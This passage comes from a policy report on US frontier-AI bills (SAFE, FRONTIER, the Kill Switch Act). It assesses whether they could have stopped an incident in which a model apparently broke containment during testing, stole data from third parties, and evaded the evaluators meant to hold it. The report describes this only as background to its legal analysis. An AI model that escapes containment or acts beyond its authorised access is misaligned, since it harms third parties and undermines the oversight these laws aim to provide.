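| Sanders and Casar's ban | Only if the model counts as superintelligence | During development | Prosecutors and courts |

Under the rules in force, no authority in the table can simply order the developer to stop using the model. Most of these authorities depend on the model reaching someone other than the developer, or on the developer's consent. The data theft might break ordinary hacking laws, but those laws are mainly aimed at people who intend to break in, and nobody at the company intended to.

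SAFE fits the case best, but even its main safeguard might come too late. The draft requires a test before internal deployment, and in this case the test itself causes the harm. If government evaluators ran the test, they could also fail to contain the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. The commerce secretary's emergency power would help only after someone noticed the attack, and OpenAI missed the warnings for weeks despite having far better access than any official.

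SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim could then recover its losses without proving that anyone at the developer intended the attack. If a break-in did little damage, the developer would owe little, so liability would give it only a modest reason to improve containment unless it also feared a much worse accident.

FRONTIER's power to suspend development applies earlier than SAFE's tests, but its threshold is much higher. The theft of some data falls well short of a catastrophe, so officials would have to argue that the same model might soon do something far worse. Amodei concluded this from the real attack, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

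### The chances of a binding law

Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which makes hearings and votes on frontier AI much more likely. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

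Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far.

A law could also take effect too late for the models that prompted it. SAFE would give the commerce secretary its emergency power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after enactment, which would be September 2028 if Trump signed it in March 2027. Open-weight models may match Mythos Preview by June 2027. If they do, any developer could test and use such models for more than a year before the government's standards applied.
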